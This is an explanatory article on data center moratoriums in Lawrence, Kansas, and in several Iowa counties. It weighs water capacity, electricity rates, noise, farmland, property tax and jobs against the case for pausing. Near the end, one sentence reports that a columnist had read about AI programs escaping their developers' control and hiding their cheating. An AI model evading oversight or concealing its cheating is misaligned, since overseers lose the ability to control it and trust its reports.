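### Water depends on the cooling system

Servers give off heat, and a cooling system moves it outdoors. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes a common design with three loops. The first carries heat away from the servers, in air or liquid. The second carries it to a chiller, and the third releases it outside, often through a cooling tower that sprays warm water into moving air, where some of the water evaporates.

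The second loop recirculates the same liquid, and so does the first if it uses liquid. So a developer could truthfully advertise closed-loop cooling for a building whose tower evaporates water all summer. A town that wants to save water has to ask about the outdoor loop.

Some data centers instead use a dry cooler, which blows outside air over a heat exchanger and evaporates no water. Masanet explains that if the servers can run on coolant as warm as 45°C (113°F), a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C (104°F). The owner usually still needs water to fill the cooling loops at the start.

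Water use varies widely between data center designs. Amazon's data centers used 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and Google's used 1.15, according to Amazon figures in The Executive Brief's *Amazon reports 2.5 billion gallons of datacenter water use in 2025*. Amazon chose the comparison and had an interest in it. A data center with a constant 100-megawatt computing load would use about 76,000 gallons a day at Amazon's rate and about 730,000 at Google's. The International Energy Agency's average for a 100-megawatt data center in the United States is roughly 190,000 gallons a day on site and 530,000 in total, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Most of the difference is presumably water used at power plants.

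Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used 1.746 billion gallons of water in 2025, the most of any Google location, Cardinal News (2026) reported. That averages 4.8 million gallons a day. Salix doesn't know yet whether Google would build something similar there.

Data centers can use a large share of a town's water even though they use little of the country's. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to Latitude Media (2026). Nationally, Google points out, data centers use less than 1% of the water that Americans put on their lawns.

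Annual totals can also hide how much water a data center uses on its peak days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a data center's peak daily water use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. Those peaks come during heat waves, when residents also use the most water. A large data center with evaporative cooling can need more than a million gallons on such a day, and some planned ones would need as much as eight million. A representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" when a data center asked for six million gallons a day.

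### Does Lawrence have enough water?

Lawrence has much more spare water capacity than Newton County. Its two water plants can produce 41 million gallons a day, and from 2015 to 2024 they averaged 10.5 million, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Some leaders are now stating a new reason*. But the city has to be able to meet demand on its busiest day, and the record is 24.6 million gallons, set in 2012. On a day like that, it would have 16.4 million gallons to spare, a little over half the 30.5 million it has on an average day.

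In *Should Lawrence ban data centers?* (2026), Lawrence Journal-World editor Chad Lawhorn considered a data center that would use 600 million gallons of water a year, the amount planned for a project in southwest Kansas. He estimated that Lawrence residents may put close to a billion gallons a year on their lawns.

That data center would use an average of 1.6 million gallons a day. If it needed six times that on its busiest day, Lawrence could supply the total of about 10 million gallons. At ten times the average, it would need all 16.4 million. The margin also depends on both plants running. Mike Lawless, a city utilities official, told Lawrence Business Magazine (2021) that neither plant could supply a peak day alone.

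Lawrence could therefore probably serve one data center of that size, as long as the contract limited its use on hot days. A site that used as much as Google's in Council Bluffs would be much riskier, because it would exceed the spare capacity if its use on the busiest day were three and a half times its average.

A large water customer could even help residents of Lawrence. The city expanded its water and sewer plants for growth that never came, and rates have been rising by an average of 9% a year. "If we had grown more, the rates would be lower, absolutely," Mayor Brad Finkeldei told the Journal-World. City staff disagree that unneeded capacity is the main reason for the increases, but a data center that paid the full cost of its water would still help residents pay for the plants.

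This spare capacity is a good reason for Lawrence to study data centers before banning them. It is a weaker reason to allow one immediately, because in July the city had no rule limiting daily water use.

### Electric bills

Saving water can mean using more electricity. Han and colleagues cite a large technology company's estimate that evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana campuses would cut electricity demand when the grid is busiest by 25–35% compared with dry cooling. Google makes a similar argument for evaporative cooling where water is plentiful, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026).

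A town that requires dry cooling keeps the water it saves, but customers across the utility's territory may share the cost of the extra power dry cooling uses. Town officials therefore have a reason to favor dry cooling even where evaporative cooling would make more sense for the region. Supervisors in Linn County, Iowa, have discussed requiring closed-loop water systems, and Woodbury County's outline would require efficient cooling.

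Data centers use a lot of power by local standards. The Kansas Legislative Research Department estimates that all the data centers in Kansas together use about 0.4 terawatt-hours a year. One 75-megawatt data center running constantly would use about 0.66 terawatt-hours a year.

Whether residents pay more depends mostly on how the utility charges its biggest customers. Under the rate plan that Kansas regulators approved in 2025, a new customer that needs 75 megawatts or more must accept these terms, according to KSAL's *Data Center Discussion*:

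- a contract of 12 to 17 years
- a payment for at least 80% of the power it has reserved, even in months when it uses less
- collateral worth two years of minimum bills
- the cost of any transmission upgrades it needs

These terms protect other customers if a data center closes early or never uses the power it asked for. They don't apply to a new 60-megawatt data center. KSAL also advises communities to watch for rate cases in which a utility seeks to recover the cost of new lines and substations.

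The Kansas Legislative Research Department lists 12 states with special electricity rates for large customers. Georgia and Iowa are not among them, though utilities in both states can negotiate similar terms in individual contracts. In Linn County, Iowa, supervisor Kirsten Running-Marquardt said the utility Alliant Energy planned to supply two Cedar Rapids data centers from a proposed 720-megawatt gas plant, and that ordinary ratepayers would share infrastructure costs.

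A local moratorium can't do much about electric rates. Lawrence is in the same rate territory as De Soto, where developers have proposed about five data centers. If those projects raise rates, Lawrence residents will pay more whether or not their city has a data center, as Lawhorn argued in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence's data center moratorium is wrong in one way* (2026). The people who came to City Hall were reasonably worried about their bills, but state regulators were the ones who could act on that concern.

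### Noise, farmland and secrecy

Cooling equipment runs day and night, and its low hum can travel several hundred feet, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Ordinary decibel readings can miss that hum, so a town may struggle to enforce a noise limit after a data center opens. Dry coolers could make the problem worse because they rely on fans. The easiest protection is distance, which a town has to require before construction starts. A pause is therefore more useful against noise than against high electric bills.

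How much the loss of farmland matters depends partly on scale. Linn County has about 3,500 acres tied to data center development, including land inside cities, supervisor Brandy Meisheid said in the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026). That is less than 1% of the county, but it matters a great deal to someone whose house faces it, and the land is unlikely to be farmed again. Steve Corey, who lives near the Salix site, told the Woodbury County supervisors that data centers belonged in industrial areas, Iowa Public Radio reported.

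Farmers who sell their land to developers may make a lot of money. Cindy Boland, a labor organizer who spoke at the Linn County meeting, estimated that developers had paid nearly $100 million above market value for farmland there.

Replacing a farm with a data center doesn't always increase water use. The chief engineer of Kansas's water agency said a million gallons a day for a year would grow about six circles of corn, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. A circle is the area one rotating sprinkler covers, usually about 125 acres, so a data center using that much water would match about 750 acres of irrigated corn. Developers of the southwest Kansas site said their project would use less than a fifth of the water the irrigated fields there use now. But where farmers rely on rain, all of a data center's water use is new.

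Residents' complaints about secrecy are well founded. The Kansas Department of Commerce says large technology companies commonly compare several sites at once under confidential code names, and that many of these inquiries never become projects. Companies have an ordinary business reason to hide their names, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. Secrecy is harder to justify after a data center opens. The public learned how much water Google used in The Dalles only after *The Oregonian* went to court for the records.

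The Kansas Legislative Research Department counts 13 states that require data centers to report their water use, including Kansas but not Georgia or Iowa. A moratorium alone doesn't require developers to disclose anything, so a town that wants this information has to write rules that make them disclose their expected water and power use before a vote.

### Where the $4 million comes from

The Lawrence Journal-World estimated in April that a $200 million data center without a local tax abatement would pay nearly $4 million a year in property tax to Lawrence and Douglas County combined. Kansas taxes commercial real estate on 25% of its value, so a $200 million property has an assessed value of $50 million. A mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value.

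| Government | Levy in mills | Tax on $50 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Lawrence | 33.186 | $1.66 million | Lawrence Journal-World |
| Douglas County | 40.669 | $2.03 million | Douglas County, Kansas |
| Total | 73.855 | $3.69 million | |

The city's figure is the 2026 maximum reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence City Commission to consider setting flat mill levy for 2026 budget* (2025). The county's figure comes from Douglas County, Kansas' *Proposed 2027 Douglas County budget includes flat mill levy* (2026). The owner would also pay school taxes.

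The estimate is right if the whole $200 million is taxable, but much of it probably wouldn't be. Kansas exempts commercial and industrial machinery and equipment bought after June 30, 2006, according to the Kansas Department of Revenue's *Kansas Property Tax Exemptions*. Servers would presumably qualify, and in an AI data center they can cost more than the building. If half the $200 million went to exempt equipment, the city and county would collect about $1.85 million a year.

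But $200 million is small for this industry. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) puts the capital cost of that campus at $9 billion for 237 megawatts of computing. At the same cost per megawatt, $200 million would buy only about five megawatts. A data center large enough to worry its neighbors would cost far more and could pay far more tax, even with its servers exempt.

The money would help, but it wouldn't change local budgets much. The county's share, $2.03 million before any exemption, is about 1% of its proposed $201.5 million budget.

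A tax abatement could take away much of the revenue for years. In Jerome Township, Ohio, county officials approved 10-year abatements for Amazon's two data centers. Trustee Wezlynn Davis said data centers offered "minimal jobs and a low return on investment," according to WYSU (2025). The trustees adopted a nine-month moratorium. A town can avoid this problem by refusing the abatement, if the decision is its own, but the developer may then prefer a town that offers one.

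### How many jobs?

A working data center typically employs about 100 people, according to the Kansas Policy Institute, a group that favors building them. Senate Bill 98, the Kansas sales tax exemption, requires only 20 jobs.

Even 100 jobs would make little difference in Lawrence, which has about 97,000 residents. They would matter much more in Salix, although many of the workers would probably commute from Sioux City. Construction employs more people for a few years, which explains why the building trades have sent speakers to so many of these meetings.

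In a city like Lawrence, tax revenue seems to be a better argument for a data center than jobs, but supporters mention jobs more often. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of the people who favored a local data center mentioned jobs, and only 13% mentioned tax revenue.

### Does a pause drive investment away?

Cheri Monahan of ITC Midwest, a transmission company, warned the Linn County supervisors that a moratorium "risks putting opportunities on hold or losing them entirely." If a $200 million data center opened two years late in Lawrence, for example, the city and county would miss at most about $7.4 million in tax, but if the developer went to De Soto instead, they would lose the revenue for as long as the data center operated.

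A pause may delay a project by less than its full length. A grid connection can take five to ten years, and a moratorium on zoning applications doesn't stop a developer from negotiating with the utility. A company that already has power and a customer is more likely to leave. None had applied in Milton, Lawrence or rural Woodbury County, so those governments didn't turn away any known project.

Lawhorn argued in September that Lawrence didn't need a moratorium because the city could simply deny any data center that would be too noisy or use too much water. That was too optimistic then, but it became much more reasonable in October, when the city adopted its special use permit requirement. Lawrence can now refuse bad projects while still considering good ones, so the moratorium's main remaining benefit is time to write the standards.

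### The Linn County dissent

Sami Scheetz cast the only vote against Linn County's 18-month pause in July. He called residents' concerns "completely legitimate," but he thought the pause would make residents less safe.

Linn County spent about eight months and hired three outside consultants to write its data center ordinance, which the supervisors adopted unanimously in February. It requires a developer to complete an independent water study and sign binding agreements on water use and economic development. The supervisors can still reject any rezoning. In a newspaper column that month, *Linn County's data center ordinance is pro-community*, Scheetz (2026) offered the ordinance as an answer to residents who asked what they would get from data centers.

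According to the Corridor Business Journal, he made these points against the pause:

1. Nobody had applied under the ordinance yet, so the county would be suspending rules it had never tested.
2. The pause would apply only to unincorporated land, and every city in the county could go on approving data centers.
3. Developers would therefore go to places with weaker rules.

His third point is especially worrying for small towns, which have few staff to negotiate with a company like Google. Scheetz moved to send the question to the planning commission for a hearing, and lost. He then proposed a nine-month pause, but nobody seconded it.

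Meisheid had supported the ordinance, but she proposed the moratorium because, she said, the county now faced as many as 12 data center buildings in Cedar Rapids, six near Palo, and possible sites elsewhere. Jon Lee, a resident, said that rules explain how to build one data center, but "only a pause tells us how many we can survive." An engineering firm had told Meisheid it would take about 17 months to gather enough data for a regional water report.

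This is a good answer to Scheetz's first point, because an ordinance that judges projects one at a time can approve ten data centers that are each acceptable but together use too much water. But most of the projects Meisheid listed were in or near cities, where the pause has no effect, and the supervisors adopted no timetable for the study.

The evidence on his third point is mixed. Google turned to Palo before the moratorium, while the ordinance was in force, so strict rules, like a pause, can push a developer into a town. Palo also finished its own data center ordinance that summer, according to Direct Message News, so a small town may be able to protect itself.

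Scheetz was probably right about Linn County. The supervisors could already refuse every rezoning, and they could have commissioned the water study without suspending the ordinance. His argument is much weaker in places like Milton and Woodbury County, which had no data center rules to suspend. Even there, a county would do well to offer its towns help with their own rules before it pauses.

### Is it a ban in disguise?

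The Kansas Policy Institute accepts setbacks and noise standards but warns against turning zoning into "a backdoor ban on the infrastructure behind modern commerce." A developer could make the same complaint about a moratorium if a council keeps extending it.

Dominique Sexton said in Lawrence that a pause is temporary and neutral. That is true of all three moratoriums as written, since each has an end date. Whether they are neutral in practice depends on politics, and political pressure favors extending them. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Letting a pause expire is therefore riskier for a council member than extending it. DeKalb County and Marietta both extended their pauses after residents objected to the rules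 that would have replaced them.

The accusation is therefore fair against only some governments. The best test is whether staff publish drafts and the council votes on them. A council that wants a ban should say so and defend it, because developers could then stop spending money on sites they will never be allowed to use.

### Is it too weak?

Some critics think a moratorium does too little. Wayne Kenniker cast the only vote against a yearlong pause in Dubuque County, Iowa, calling it "not proper protection" for residents or the county, according to KHAK. He was right that a pause has no lasting effect by itself, so Lawrence's permanent permit requirement is important.

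In his September column, Lawhorn wrote that he thought a two-year pause was a mistake for Lawrence acting alone but would be wise if every American city adopted one. He had been reading about AI programs that escaped their developers' control and hid their cheating, and he doubted that President Trump, who called such fears a "hoax," would agree to federal regulation. He thought thousands of local moratoriums might make the industry more willing to accept regulation.

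A town that paused data centers over the behavior of AI programs would give up tax revenue for a benefit shared by the whole country, and developers could still build in any town that refused to join. The pause could also be hard to defend in court, since local zoning power is meant for problems such as noise and traffic, and a judge might not accept the behavior of AI programs as a reason to stop a building.
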